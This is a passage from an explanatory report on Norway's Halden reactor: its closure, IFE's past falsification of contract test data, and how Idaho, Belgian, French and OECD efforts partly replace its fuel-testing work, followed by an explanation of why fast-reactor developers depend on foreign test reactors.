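When IFE announced the closure, it said that many countries regarded the reactor as a strategic asset for testing fuel and components. The loss-of-coolant tests, which ran until 2017, support this view and show that the reactor was still useful for research. Heen and colleagues thought it might be sensible, for nuclear safety, to keep Halden open until Jules Horowitz was ready. Closing it earlier would set back planned research on what went wrong at Fukushima. However, most of that benefit would go to countries with nuclear power stations, while Norway bore the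 financial risk.

### JEEP II and the clean-up

IFE still had a smaller reactor, JEEP II at Kjeller, which had run since 1967. After the Halden decision, Holcombe and colleagues proposed using it for some instrumented fuel tests, subject to approval. JEEP II produced only 2 megawatts and its coolant was little more than 50 °C, so it could not have replaced Halden. But it would have kept some irradiation work in Norway.

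IFE stopped JEEP II for scheduled maintenance in December 2018 and found corrosion the following month on several parts important to safety. On 25 April 2019 the board closed this reactor too, leaving Norway with no operating reactor. IFE said the repair would have required a long shutdown and cost more than it could afford, and that it could not count on help from the state.

Parliament did decide in 2021 that the state would take full responsibility for the clean-up and cover all necessary costs, according to IFE's annual report on its nuclear work. The whole clean-up will take decades. On 1 April 2025 IFE transferred the Halden reactor and 125 employees to Norwegian Nuclear Decommissioning, a state agency founded in 2018. About 100 IFE employees stayed in Halden to continue research on nuclear power and safety. Before the transfer, in January 2025, IFE had found worn material in a storage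 pond for spent fuel. The regulator, now called the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (DSA), inspected the pond and found nine breaches of the rules. It judged the situation less acute than it had first feared, according to its *Several non-compliances uncovered in Halden* (2025).

### Manipulated test results

IFE manipulated some of Halden's past results, but this came to light only after the reactor had closed. In spring 2019, when IFE was interviewing staff about its reorganisation and planning to move old results into a new database, employees alleged misconduct in private contract work between 1997 and 2002. IFE hired an investigation firm, Kvamme Associates, which worked on the case until June 2021. The regulator, DSA, supervised the investigation and published its own findings in *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* in October 2024. The investigators reviewed eight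 projects for seven customers in Japan, Canada, the United States and France. They found misconduct in five projects, for four customers.

IFE altered some of the data in software. A program called the Test Fuel Data Bank converted the sensors' voltages into temperatures and pressures. In some projects, IFE added a step, hidden from ordinary users, that altered the voltages before conversion so that the results matched what the contract required. The control room received correct readings from a separate system.

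In other projects IFE changed the experiment itself without telling the customer. A DSA official sent the NRC details of one alleged case from 1994 to 1997 (Sneve, 2020). The customer wanted to know how fuel deteriorates after water enters a cracked rod. The design called for small valves within 50 millimetres of the fuel, but these failed after a few weeks in the original rig, IFA-600. In its replacement, IFA-622, IFE allegedly used ordinary valves about 16 metres away, outside the reactor. Water would then have reached the fuel quite differently than it does through a real crack. IFE allegedly made two sets of drawings, one of them for the customer. At that point the investigators had concluded only that misconduct was more likely than not. DSA's final report confirms that IFE moved a valve without telling a customer, and that in at least one case it kept two sets of drawings.

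IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* dates the misconduct to between 1995 and 2003. DSA gives a longer period. It found that IFE falsified temperatures for Mitsubishi from July 1999 to November 2002, and that the coolant in a project for the Canadian company AECL ran in the wrong direction from 1995 to 2016.

One altered rig also leaked contaminated water in 1997. The leak released 5.7 per cent of the annual limit for iodine-131, a slightly larger share than in 2016, and exposed staff to extra radiation. DSA found no sign that IFE had reported the leak.

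Both the investigators and DSA attribute the misconduct to financial pressure. IFE was short of money in the early 1990s and depended on a few important private customers. A failed test could mean a delay, an expensive rebuild or a lost contract. Some managers at the time took part in the misconduct or knew about it. The dependence on private contracts later made the reactor unaffordable.

The investigators found no evidence of misconduct in the joint programme, which included the loss-of-coolant tests. They thought this was because all the member countries could see the results. That explanation is plausible, but the investigators relied on interviews, documents and a sample of experiments, so IFE's later claim that they had ruled out irregularities in the joint programme is too strong.

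DSA contacted regulators in the affected countries so they could make their own checks. In May 2020 an NRC official asked for the reports to help find the right experts. Three of the customers, responsible for four of the projects, said that safety had not been affected, because they had not used the results or had given them little weight. The remaining customer had not answered by October 2024. DSA concluded that IFE had broken the conditions of its licence, and told it to keep the affected results out of its research and to stop making them available. IFE and DSA both reported the matter to Økokrim, Norway's authority for economic and environmental crime. Økokrim dismissed both complaints, mainly because the offences were presumably too old to prosecute, according to IFE's *Økokrim dismisses formal complaint*.

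## How much of Halden's work has been replaced?

Less than two weeks after IFE announced that Halden would close, fuel specialists met in Idaho to work out where else its experiments could be done. They expected American and European reactors to take over most kinds of test within a few years. By late 2025 Idaho National Laboratory had regained the ability to run a basic loss-of-coolant test and could prepare used commercial fuel for further experiments, but it had not finished the new water loops, the most important part of the plan.

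### The 2018 gap assessment

Regulators, fuel vendors and operators of other test reactors attended the meeting on 9 and 10 July 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Leads Effort to Fill Testing Void Created by Norwegian Reactor Shutdown* (2018). Teams from Global Nuclear Fuel, Framatome and Westinghouse had planned to test accident-tolerant fuel (ATF) at Halden and now needed another site. The participants agreed that no single facility could replicate Halden, but that other reactors had many of its capabilities or could add them.

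Jensen and colleagues turned this discussion into a report and finished it in December. They listed the kinds of test that Halden could do, such as running a complete rod in a loop, ramping its power or simulating an accident. They then recorded which of these tests each of 13 other reactors, two of them not yet operating, could do now, had done in the past, or had a design for. Staff from most of the reactors checked the entries. The survey did not cover Russian or Chinese reactors.

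Every kind of test could plausibly move to at least one other reactor, and the report concluded that ATF developers could manage without Halden if the government invested enough. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the survey recorded whether a reactor could do a test but not how many samples it could take, and some entries were only designs. No surveyed reactor could run a loss-of-coolant test at the time. Jensen and colleagues estimated that the other reactors' water loops probably had half of Halden's capacity in total. They warned that recovering the volume of testing would be difficult even with several facilities, especially for companies outside the ATF programme.

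The report made five recommendations to the Department of Energy:

1. Learn from Halden's staff by working with them directly.
2. Add at least two water loops to the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) and finish a loss-of-coolant device for TREAT, the transient test reactor nearby.
3. Set up equipment in Idaho to refabricate used fuel rods.
4. Qualify Halden's instruments for use in American reactors.
5. Concentrate American testing at one or a few centres, and persuade the state of Idaho to admit used commercial fuel.

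The fifth recommendation was that Europe have its own centre, so that one closure could not again remove a capability from both continents. Vendors also wanted to deal with fewer laboratories, because they have to check quality assurance at each one that supplies data. The authors worked for the laboratory that stood to receive most of the money, but the vendors at the workshop favoured the same arrangement.

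Several of the dates in the report have since slipped:

| Capability | Date expected in 2018 | Progress since |
|---|---|---|
| Two new water loops in the ATR | 2022 | Project still under way in October 2025 |
| Loss-of-coolant device in TREAT | 2021 | First commissioning test in September 2023 |
| Refabrication of used rods in Idaho | 2020 for basic work, end of 2021 for fitting instruments inside the fuel | Refabricated commercial rod ready for testing by 2025 |
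| Jules Horowitz Reactor in France | 2022 | First chain reaction now expected in 2032 |

### Two new loops in the ATR

The best test positions in the ATR are nine "flux traps", spaces that the reactor's fuel curves around. The US Navy uses most of them, and programmes such as the TRISO fuel tests were competing for the rest. Boiling water in a flux trap would also disturb the reactor's power. Idaho's engineers therefore chose positions further out, in the beryllium that surrounds the core and reflects neutrons back into it. Steam there has little effect on the chain reaction, so one loop can reproduce the conditions in a boiling-water reactor and the other those in a pressurised-water reactor.

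Fewer neutrons reach these outer positions. To compensate, the engineers would put an ordinary ATR fuel element beside the loop, which calculations suggest would raise the thermal flux by 10 to 15 per cent, to about Halden's level. DeHart, a reactor physicist at the laboratory, estimated the power of a test rod there at about 18 kilowatts per metre, between the figures for Halden and a typical pressurised-water reactor. By these estimates, the conditions are a good match.

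Halden's capacity has not been replaced. Each of the ATR's two new loops has room for a two-by-two array of rods. With 30-centimetre rods stacked end to end, that makes 16 rods per loop and 32 in all. Halden had ten or eleven loops, and DeHart counts up to 25 other positions for instrumented experiments. The number of loops matters more than the number of rods, because all the rods in a loop share the same water. Halden could run about ten different water chemistries at once, whereas the ATR will be able to run three, counting its existing civilian loop. Running a rod until it leaks could also put half of the new capacity out of use while staff clean the loop.

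Power ramps will be harder to schedule too, although ramp testing was one of the main reasons for building the ATR loops, according to *Feasibility of Power Ramp Testing in the Advanced Test Reactor*, an Idaho paper. The loops would use the same method as Halden, with helium-3 gas around the rod to absorb neutrons. The gas can only lower a rod's power below what the reactor would otherwise produce, so the reactor's own power limits how high a ramp can go. Jensen and colleagues calculated that fresh fuel would reach 17 to 21 kilowatts per metre in an ordinary ATR run and 37 to 46 in a high-power run. High-power runs last about ten days and happen once or twice a year, so a developer who needs a severe ramp may have to wait months for one.

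The project also missed its best opportunity to install the loops. In 2021 the ATR's operators began replacing the reactor's internal parts, a rare overhaul that gave engineers access to places they can't normally reach. Jensen and colleagues had said that installing the loops then would require extra funding by the start of fiscal year 2020. During that fiscal year, Idaho National Laboratory was still preparing the paperwork to decide whether the loops counted as a capital asset project. Work later stopped during what the laboratory calls "a brief funding hiatus" and restarted in March 2022. The overhaul did provide a new top plate with eight extra openings for loops to be installed later.

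Idaho National Laboratory's *Expanding ATR Loop Testing Capability* reports that the team finished the conceptual design, which it counts as 30 per cent of the design work, in fiscal year 2023. Some parts were well on the way to the 60 per cent stage, and the team had begun ordering components with long delivery times. The project was still under way in October 2025, more than three years after the original date. Late funding and the time needed for design explain much of the delay, and nothing in this history suggests that the loops are technically impossible.

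Developers still depend on the old loop. In July 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Light-Water Reactor Fuels Testing in Idaho National Laboratory's Advanced Test Reactor R1* revised a plan to irradiate chromium-coated fuel rods there, adding a few rods made with fresh fuel from Japanese partners.

In September 2021, DeHart compared Halden's loops and instrumented positions with what Idaho was building and concluded that "ATR is not going to replace Halden". He thought the closure had perhaps hurt ATF testing most, and that the new loops would come too late to help it. He expected them to be installed in about 2023, so the later delays strengthen his conclusion. He also asked whether water-cooled reactors would still matter as much after about 2040. If they don't, a full replacement for Halden might be useful for only a short time.

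### Loss-of-coolant tests at TREAT

The TREAT project has gone better. Idaho was already developing a device for loss-of-coolant tests on ATF before Halden closed, and the closure made the work more urgent. The device, a capsule called TWIST, holds a fuel sample in water and surrounds it with electric heaters, as Halden's rig did.

The test takes only minutes. TREAT runs at high power for several seconds to bring the fuel to the right temperature. Operators then cut the power and release the water, as at Halden.

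TREAT can follow fuel as it moves during a test, using a hodoscope, a bank of detectors that picks up fast neutrons from the sample. Halden's experimenters scanned the rod afterwards. The hodoscope could help determine when fuel slides into a ballooned tube, which Jernkvist could only estimate from simulations. But TREAT cannot hold a rod at steady power for the seven or eight hours that Halden used before an accident test.

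TWIST needed more room than TREAT's existing safety container offered. Anderson and Michelich (2023) show the old container, 6.3 centimetres across, beside a new one of 19.8 centimetres, which engineers conceived in about 2020 and first used in September 2023. The original schedule had called for a working device about a year after they conceived the new container. The first commissioning test followed at the end of fiscal year 2023, and Idaho National Laboratory planned three more for the following year. The U.S. Department of Energy (2023) called it the first American test of its kind in more than 35 years, and said that Russia was the only other country able to do similar experiments.

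The commissioning series used fresh fuel to check that the equipment worked. Fresh fuel does not crumble, so to extend Halden's main discovery, TREAT must run the same test on high-burnup fuel. Armstrong, Mihelish and colleagues, in *High-Burnup Fuel-Coolant Interaction Analysis Supporting Fuel Safety Testing at Idaho National Laboratory*, describe such experiments as due "in the near future". They were working out how violently hot fragments might react with the water in the capsule, which the laboratory needs to know before it runs the test. A larger version with flowing water and room for several rods was supposed to follow about two years after the capsule, but Idaho was still developing a flowing-water loop for TREAT in October 2025.

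Furnaces at Oak Ridge, Studsvik and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency can replace part of Halden's work. Jensen and colleagues recommended using furnaces alongside reactor tests, and considered the reactor tests most valuable for new materials whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

### Getting used fuel to the reactors

TREAT cannot age fuel, and the ATR has too few loops to age much of it. Both therefore need rods already aged in commercial power stations, and in 2018 Idaho did not allow those rods into the state.

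The ban comes from a 1995 settlement between Idaho and the Department of Energy, reached after the state challenged the department's plans for storing spent fuel at the laboratory. The settlement barred the laboratory from receiving spent fuel from commercial power stations, set deadlines for removing and treating old waste, and let the state stop all spent-fuel shipments if the department missed them. In 2011 Idaho agreed to waive the ban for small research quantities. But the department then missed a deadline at the end of 2012 for treating liquid high-level waste, because its new treatment plant was not working.

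In December 2014 the department asked permission for two shipments of fuel for research. Idaho's governor and attorney general supported the research, but refused to waive the ban on shipments until the treatment plant was processing old waste. Neither shipment arrived. Some of the research moved to other laboratories and the rest went ahead without the fuel. The ban could have left new test equipment with little to test. Jensen and colleagues considered it a high risk to the ATF programme's long-term success, and they found no comparable problem at any other facility they surveyed.

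The ban has since eased. In 2024, ten years after the department's request, the laboratory received 25 commercial fuel rods under an agreement between the state and the federal government. In 2025 it ran a transient test in TREAT on fuel from one of them. Access to commercial fuel still depends on agreements with the state.

Transport was a smaller problem. The American NAC-LWT cask can carry full-length rods, which are about four metres long. For rods from Europe, Jensen and colleagues favoured the TN-Lab, a new cask that is faster because it can travel by air. Its cavity is only 30 centimetres long, so a European hot cell would first have to cut the rods. Some European reactor operators hesitate to accept unusual materials because they have no agreed way to dispose of them. A developer with an unconventional fuel may have to arrange for its return before the test can start.

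Once a rod reaches Idaho, technicians must refabricate it. The laboratory planned to cut and reseal rods in an existing hot cell and fit instruments in a new shielded cell beside TREAT, using equipment that IFE's staff would help design and build. The 2025 test used a refabricated commercial rod, so the laboratory can now do at least the basic work. Some ATF will need new methods. Silicon carbide cladding, for example, is a ceramic, so technicians cannot weld an end plug to it as they would to metal. For such fuels, Jensen and colleagues suggested making some lead test rods in short segments that fit a test rig without cutting.

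Skills are harder to move than equipment. At the July 2018 workshop, Helge Thoresen, a research manager at IFE, said that many of Halden's scientists and technicians wanted to continue in nuclear research and had little interest in dismantling reactors. They wanted job security, so he wanted new projects in place quickly. He also warned that teaching others to make Halden's position sensors might take some time. Idaho started joint projects with IFE on water loops, ramp tests and instruments, but many of IFE's employees moved to the decommissioning agency in 2025. Every year of delay in Idaho has made it less likely that the people who ran Halden's loops will be available to help start the new ones.

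### Belgium, France and a shared programme

Belgium's BR2 was the strongest European candidate in 2018. Its operator had recently replaced the reactor's beryllium core structure and expected the new one to last another 20 years. Sven van den Berghe, who represented the operator at the workshop, said power ramps were BR2's greatest strength and suggested leaving loss-of-coolant tests to TREAT.

BR2 had no water loop for testing fuel rods when Halden closed. CALLISTO had served that purpose since the 1990s, but the operator dismantled it in 2015. After Halden's closure the operator hurried to design a successor, which it hoped to have by mid-2020, and planned to copy Halden's pumps and other support equipment. BR2 did have a pressurised capsule in which water boils around the rod, condenses on a cooler wall and runs back down. The capsule reproduces a power station's heat and pressure without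 pumps, but gives less control over the water than a loop does. In 2018 BR2's helium-3 system was out of use, so operators could ramp a rod only by changing the power of the whole reactor. They expected to restore the system in 2020.

Halden existed mainly to test fuel, but BR2, like the ATR, has other customers, for whom it produces medical and industrial isotopes. Jensen and colleagues thought BR2 had enough spare room for both isotope production and fuel testing. Fuel developers still have to fit their tests around BR2's busy isotope business, and around the Navy's work at the ATR in Idaho.

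France's Jules Horowitz Reactor comes closest to replacing Halden. Its designers planned water loops, loss-of-coolant tests, room for about twenty experiments, and a device that ramps a rod's power by moving it towards or away from the core. It also has a much higher neutron flux than Halden, so it could age materials faster. In 2018 its official start date was 2022, which Jensen and colleagues already considered too uncertain for the first ATF products. The first chain reaction is now expected in 2032, about fourteen years after Halden closed, and useful fuel data will take longer. Heen and colleagues had expected the reactor to take over some of Halden's work by 2023 at the latest, so anyone who relied on it when deciding whether to support Halden made a serious mistake.

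The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has tried to preserve Halden's joint research by spreading it across several reactors. Its Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES-II) gives members access to test facilities around the world, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Joint NEA project performs high-burnup test* (2025). One of its projects, HERA, studies how heavily used fuel behaves in a sudden power surge. HERA had completed its first test by July 2025, probably the TREAT test on commercial fuel that Idaho had announced a few weeks earlier.

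If one reactor closes, FIDES-II protects its members better than the Halden project did. It also avoids the weakness that ruined Halden's finances, because no single operator has to keep a reactor and its crew available mainly for the programme. But members get only the test time that each host can spare, and some samples must cross borders between stages. The first HERA test restored the practice of taking fuel from a power station, refabricating it and sharing the results among many countries. It did not replace any of Halden's experiments, since Halden never ran sudden power surges of this kind.

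### The 2025 target for accident-tolerant fuel

In 2018, developers of accident-tolerant fuel (ATF) aimed to have the first products ready for ordinary use by about 2025, when a power company would replace about a third of a reactor's core with the new fuel at a normal refuelling stop. More radical designs would follow from 2028. The industry beat its target of putting test quantities into commercial reactors by 2022. But by the end of 2025, American power companies had not made the general switch to coated cladding that the programme had aimed for.

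Because Halden closed, its first irradiations of accident-tolerant fuel ended early or never started, and all three American vendor teams lost planned experiments. Jensen and colleagues found no remaining facility that could test fuel under boiling-water reactor conditions as Halden had. Global Nuclear Fuel, which makes fuel for those reactors, probably lost more than its competitors. Power ramp tests were also important for licensing, because they often determine how hard a power company may run its fuel.

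The closure was probably not the main cause, however. Jensen and colleagues described the timetable as aggressive and doubted that even Halden could have supplied enough data without lead test rods from power stations. Those rods were only beginning to enter reactors in 2018. American reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, and a rod normally stays for about three cycles, so the first ones would finish between about 2023 and 2025. Once a rod reaches a laboratory, refabrication, testing and analysis take another one or two years. Regulators then need time to review the results. Halden could not have shortened the wait for aged fuel, because fuel aged no faster there than in a power station.

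A vendor could have asked for approval earlier, using data from shorter service and accepting tighter limits on use. Halden would have been most useful in that case, since its instruments could show how a rod was changing long before the end of its life. Jensen and colleagues may have had this in mind when they concluded that the closure did not seriously threaten the programme's goals, but that ATF might not reach its full performance without new facilities. On this view, vendors could still license a coated cladding as a safe substitute for the existing one, but would find it harder to justify running it at higher power or for longer.

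Those improvements matter commercially. Steve Hayes, who directed the Department of Energy's fuel research, pointed out in 2018 that converting a reactor to new fuel is expensive and that many American reactors were already 40 to 50 years old. Each year of delay leaves an owner less time to recover the cost. A power company therefore has reason to wait for a fuel that also saves money, but Idaho is still building the loops needed to test for such savings.

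## Why do fast-reactor developers depend on foreign test reactors?

The new loops in Idaho will help only developers of fuel for water-cooled reactors. Companies such as TerraPower and GE-Hitachi are designing fast reactors, which have no moderator and are usually cooled by liquid sodium. Fast reactors can extract much more energy from natural uranium, but their neutrons do far more damage to the steel around the fuel. A developer must show that the steel will survive, most directly by leaving samples in a fast test reactor for several years. Since the United States has no such reactor, American researchers have sent samples to Russia and France, and some are waiting for a reactor in Japan to restart.

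### Why water limits the fast flux

Running a water-cooled test reactor at higher power does not solve the problem. *Preliminary Options Assessment of Versatile Irradiation Test Reactor* (Youinou, 2017), an Idaho National Laboratory study from the early planning of a new American test reactor, explains why. All the neutrons in a test reactor come from fissions in its fuel, called the driver fuel. Designers can make the thermal flux higher in a test position than in the driver fuel by surrounding it with beryllium or heavy water, which slow neutrons but absorb very few. They cannot do the same for fast neutrons, which only lose energy after they leave the fuel. The fast flux on a sample therefore cannot exceed the fast flux in the driver fuel.

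Heat sets the limit in the driver fuel. The power produced by each kilogram of fissile material is roughly proportional to

σ(fast) × φ(fast) + σ(thermal) × φ(thermal)

where φ is the neutron flux and σ, the fission cross-section, measures how readily a neutron splits a nucleus. For uranium-235, σ is 1 to 2 barns for fast neutrons and at least a few hundred barns for thermal ones (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Even if the fast flux were five times the thermal flux, thermal neutrons would cause more than 95 per cent of the fissions. They use up nearly all the heat that the coolant can carry away, so the reactor reaches its power limit while its fast flux is still modest.

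To raise the fast flux, designers have to eliminate thermal neutrons, which means removing hydrogen. A neutron needs about 15 collisions with hydrogen to slow from 2 million electronvolts to 1 electronvolt, but about 170 with sodium. In the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) and the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR), the water that cools the fuel also slows the neutrons. HFIR compensates by producing 85 megawatts from about 9 kilograms of uranium-235, whereas the ATR produces 110 megawatts from 43 kilograms. According to Youinou, HFIR would still need four to five times its power density to match Japan's Joyo or Russia's BOR-60, two small sodium-cooled reactors, and no one could cool the fuel at that power. He suggests that using heavy water as a coolant might raise the fast flux somewhat, but does not calculate by how much.

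### How long a high dose takes

A dose of 100 displacements per atom (dpa), the usual minimum for structural steels, is not enough for every use. Cladding for fuel designed to destroy long-lived nuclear waste may have to withstand hundreds of dpa, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Shear Punch Testing of BOR60 Irradiated HT-9 and 14YWT* (2018). Dividing the dose by the yearly damage rate gives the time a sample must spend in each reactor:

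| Reactor and test position | Damage rate (dpa per year) | Years to 100 dpa | Years to 200 dpa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR, narrow position near the centre | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| HFIR, position of useful size | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| HFIR, narrow position at the centre | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| BOR-60, rate achieved in one experiment | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Dedicated fast test reactor, upper estimate | 50 | 2 | 4 |

The Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee gives the rate for HFIR's larger position. The BOR-60 rate comes from *Experience in irradiation testing of low-activation structural materials in fast reactor BOR-60*, which describes a joint Russian and American test that irradiated vanadium alloys to 20 dpa in about a year. The other rates come from Youinou.

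Youinou intends his figure of up to 50 dpa a year to apply to BOR-60 as well, so the two estimates for that reactor differ by a factor of 2.5. He assumes the highest flux in the core and 300 days a year at full power. The vanadium experiment had a target of 20 dpa and may not have been placed where the flux was highest. The same flux also displaces different numbers of atoms in different metals. A developer might therefore reach 100 dpa in BOR-60 in less than five years, but it would be unwise to plan on reaching it in two years.

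Even at the slower rate, BOR-60 damages materials about three times as fast as the ATR. A 17-year test in the ATR would outlast the reactor's internal parts, which operators replace every 10 to 15 years. Youinou estimates that the ATR could deliver about 10 dpa a year at its maximum rated power, though its fuel would burn faster and need changing more often. France's Jules Horowitz Reactor should eventually reach about 16 dpa a year, or 100 dpa in a little over six years, but it will not start until 2032 at the earliest.

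The delay matters most when a material fails. If a new alloy begins to swell badly at 80 dpa, its developer would find out after about 4 years in BOR-60 or about 13 in the ATR. A second attempt in the ATR would bring the total to more than 25 years.

### Helium, burnup and heat in the wrong proportions

A developer willing to wait would still get a distorted result from an ordinary thermal reactor. Fast neutrons mostly knock atoms out of place, whereas thermal neutrons are more likely to enter a nucleus and turn it into something else. *Challenges and Solutions for Fast Neutron Irradiation of Bulk Material Specimens* (Woolstenhulme, Worrall and Downey, 2024) uses nickel as its main example. Some of the nickel ends up producing helium, which collects in the vacant sites that displaced atoms leave behind and helps them grow into voids. A steel sample from a thermal reactor can therefore have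 the right number of displacements per atom but too much helium, and may swell or become brittle at a different dose than it would in a fast reactor.

How much this matters depends on the alloy's nickel content. Ordinary 316 stainless steel is more than 10 per cent nickel. HT-9, the steel that American researchers use as the benchmark for fast-reactor cladding, contains very little. Kim, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analysed a sample at Los Alamos that was about 0.5 per cent nickel (*Ion irradiation testing of 14YWT ODS and HT-9*). Thermal reactors should therefore give a less distorted picture of HT-9 than of 316, at least for helium produced from nickel.

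In a thermal reactor, fuel also ages too quickly relative to its cladding. In the ATR's standard test for fast-reactor fuel, about 3 per cent of the heavy atoms split each year, while the cladding takes 3 to 5 dpa. By the time the fuel reaches 10 per cent burnup, the cladding has taken only 10 to 17 dpa. Japanese and Russian researchers tested fuel pins in BOR-60, a fast reactor, to 5.1 per cent burnup and 21 dpa. At that ratio, 10 per cent burnup would come with about 41 dpa. A pin tested in the ATR therefore combines well-used fuel with lightly damaged cladding. Pins can fail when swollen fuel presses on cladding that radiation has made more brittle, and a test with lightly damaged cladding could miss that failure.

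Thermal test reactors also heat fast-reactor fuel unevenly. The fuel is dense and rich in fissile atoms, so thermal neutrons cause fissions near its surface and few reach the middle. Fast neutrons penetrate further and heat the fuel more evenly. Unless the experiment corrects for this, a fuel pin in a thermal reactor produces too much of its power at the rim, and its internal temperatures don't match those in a fast reactor. The mix of isotopes in the fuel also changes differently than it would in a fast reactor, which matters particularly for fuels designed to breed plutonium or destroy waste.

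Finally, fast reactors use coolants other than water. Developers told the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee that they wanted loops containing sodium, lead, helium or molten salt. The committee tentatively concluded that adding such flowing loops to the main American test reactors might be impossible in practice. However, Woolstenhulme and colleagues cite a cadmium-wrapped sodium loop that engineers once ran inside the water-cooled Engineering Test Reactor. Since the basic physics allows such loops, the obstacle is probably the layout of today's reactors and their other commitments.

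### Filters and booster fuel

Idaho's researchers correct part of the distortion by putting the fuel in a basket lined with cadmium, which absorbs most thermal neutrons and lets most fast ones through. Heat then spreads through the fuel much as it would in a fast reactor. The basket holds a sealed capsule containing a piece of fuel as wide as a real fast-reactor pin but only 3.8 centimetres long. A gas-filled gap inside the capsule slows heat loss, so the fuel runs at fast-reactor temperatures although the surrounding water is cool. Researchers have used this method for years to compare fuels.

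A filter cannot add fast neutrons, and in practice it removes a few. Woolstenhulme and colleagues describe other drawbacks. The best absorbers, such as cadmium, boron and gadolinium, burn out the fastest, so engineers must either make them thick enough to last or replace them during the test. Boron produces helium gas as it absorbs neutrons. Europium and hafnium are expensive and become highly radioactive. A large filter can also disturb the host reactor by absorbing neutrons needed to sustain its chain reaction.

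An Idaho study, *Fast neutron irradiation capability in existing thermal test reactors* (2024), examined how far filters could help developers who want to test steel without fuel. It compared positions in the ATR and HFIR by fast flux, total dose, helium production in nickel and effect on the reactor's operating cycle. HFIR offered the highest fast flux, but adding more than a little filter material would significantly affect the reactor. The study therefore judged the ATR's Outboard A positions the most realistic near-term choice, because they have room for several capsules.

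According to Woolstenhulme and colleagues, a gadolinium-filtered position in HFIR would have a fast flux of about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, 40 times its thermal flux. By simple proportion that is about 12 dpa a year, the best rate for any filtered position they describe, but there may be room for only one capsule about 5 centimetres long. By their figures, the ATR positions would reach half that flux, and only during high-power runs. Idaho National Laboratory planned a few such runs each year from 2027, with about 50 per cent more power in that part of the core. The filter makes the damage more realistic, but even if the ATR ran that way all year, 100 dpa would take roughly as long as in the table above.

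Engineers can speed this up by surrounding the sample with a ring of extra uranium fuel, called booster fuel. Thermal neutrons from the reactor split atoms in the ring, and each fission releases two or more fast neutrons close to the sample. A cadmium-lined basket inside the ring removes the remaining thermal neutrons. Idaho's design is the Boosted Energy Advanced Spectrum Test (BEAST). With highly enriched uranium in the ring, Woolstenhulme and colleagues expected a fast flux of 10¹⁵ and about 10 dpa a year in steel. Idaho preferred low-enriched uranium, which is cheaper and available from more suppliers, but calculations for that version gave only about 7 × 10¹⁴. At that flux, steel would take about 14 years to reach 100 dpa.

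BEAST would hold larger pins than the existing baskets, and Idaho National Laboratory considered it the best way to approach full engineering scale in an existing test reactor. In March 2024 it was still a design, and the laboratory had not decided where in the ATR to put it because other programmes wanted the same space.

These methods are useful for choosing between candidate fuels, studying particular effects, such as how fuel composition changes swelling, and exposing bad ideas cheaply. They cannot show that a full-length pin will stay intact at the cladding dose it would receive in service. Similarly, Youinou concluded in 2017 that filtered tests help researchers understand some fuel behaviour but do not demonstrate a pin's reliability or how much burnup it can achieve. Woolstenhulme and colleagues are more enthusiastic about what the ATR can do, but they also consider fast-neutron testing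 crucial. All of them worked at the laboratory that runs the ATR and was chosen to host a proposed fast-neutron test reactor, so neither view is disinterested. But the low dose rates and short samples are physical limits of the tests, and they support the more cautious view.

### Ion beams and small samples

A particle accelerator can damage metal far faster than any reactor. Kim and colleagues fired iron ions at polished samples of HT-9 and 14YWT, a newer steel strengthened by tiny oxide particles. They held the samples at 450 °C and reached a peak dose of 500 dpa. At their dose rate of around a thousandth of a dpa per second, this would have taken about six days of continuous beam. BOR-60 would need 25 years to reach the same dose at the rate in the table.

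The 14YWT withstood the irradiation well, with little change in its grains, while the HT-9 developed new precipitates and its elements separated more. This supports further testing of 14YWT, but the ions penetrated only about 1.9 micrometres, less than 1 per cent of the thickness of a typical cladding tube. The HT-9 also had unexpectedly large grains, and Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the irradiation had caused them or whether their tiny microscope slice came from an unusual part of the steel. A larger volume of damaged metal would make the cause much easier to determine.

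Damage produced this quickly by an ion beam may also differ in kind from reactor damage. In a reactor, displaced atoms have far longer to move back into place before the next collision nearby, so 500 dpa from an ion beam is not directly equivalent to 500 dpa in a fast reactor. Ion beams also don't reproduce all the nuclear reactions that create helium and other new elements. Carbon can enter the metal during irradiation and suppress voids, which would make a steel seem more resistant to swelling than it is. Kim and colleagues coated their samples with silver and tungsten to prevent this. Researchers can use ion beams to rank alloys and study how damage develops, but they cannot use a piece of metal two micrometres deep to determine how a pressurised tube will creep or break.

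The US Department of Energy has funded attempts to make ion-irradiation results good enough for qualifying materials. Checking those results requires samples of the same alloys irradiated by neutrons, and one such project got its samples from Russia. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Shear Punch Testing of BOR-60 Irradiated TEM Specimens* (2017) describes discs 3 millimetres across and a quarter of a millimetre thick that had taken about 16 displacements per atom (dpa) of damage in BOR-60. Technicians pressed a punch through each disc to estimate the metal's strength. Small discs take up little of the scarce space in a reactor and are easier to ship and handle than a whole fuel pin, but they are better for measuring an alloy's strength than for finding out how a welded tube with fuel inside it will fail.

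Using small pieces of fuel can also save time, because they lose heat more easily and engineers can raise the fission rate without overheating them. In slides on the ATR's capsules, Idaho National Laboratory lists tests that burn fuel at 10 per cent a year, more than three times the rate in its standard baskets. The same slides give a damage rate of about 5 dpa a year for steel. If the cladding around a fast-burning sample took damage at that rate, it would have only 5 dpa when the fuel reached 10 per cent burnup, compared with 10 to 17 dpa in the standard test. Such a test can quickly show how burnup changes the fuel itself, but it worsens the mismatch between fuel burnup and cladding damage.

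### How the United States lost its own fast reactors

The United States used to have two reactors that avoided these compromises. Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho showed that metallic fuel worked in cladding of either stainless steel or HT-9-type steel. The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF) at Hanford, Washington, was built to test fuels and materials for larger fast reactors. FFTF stopped running in 1992 and EBR-II in 1994.

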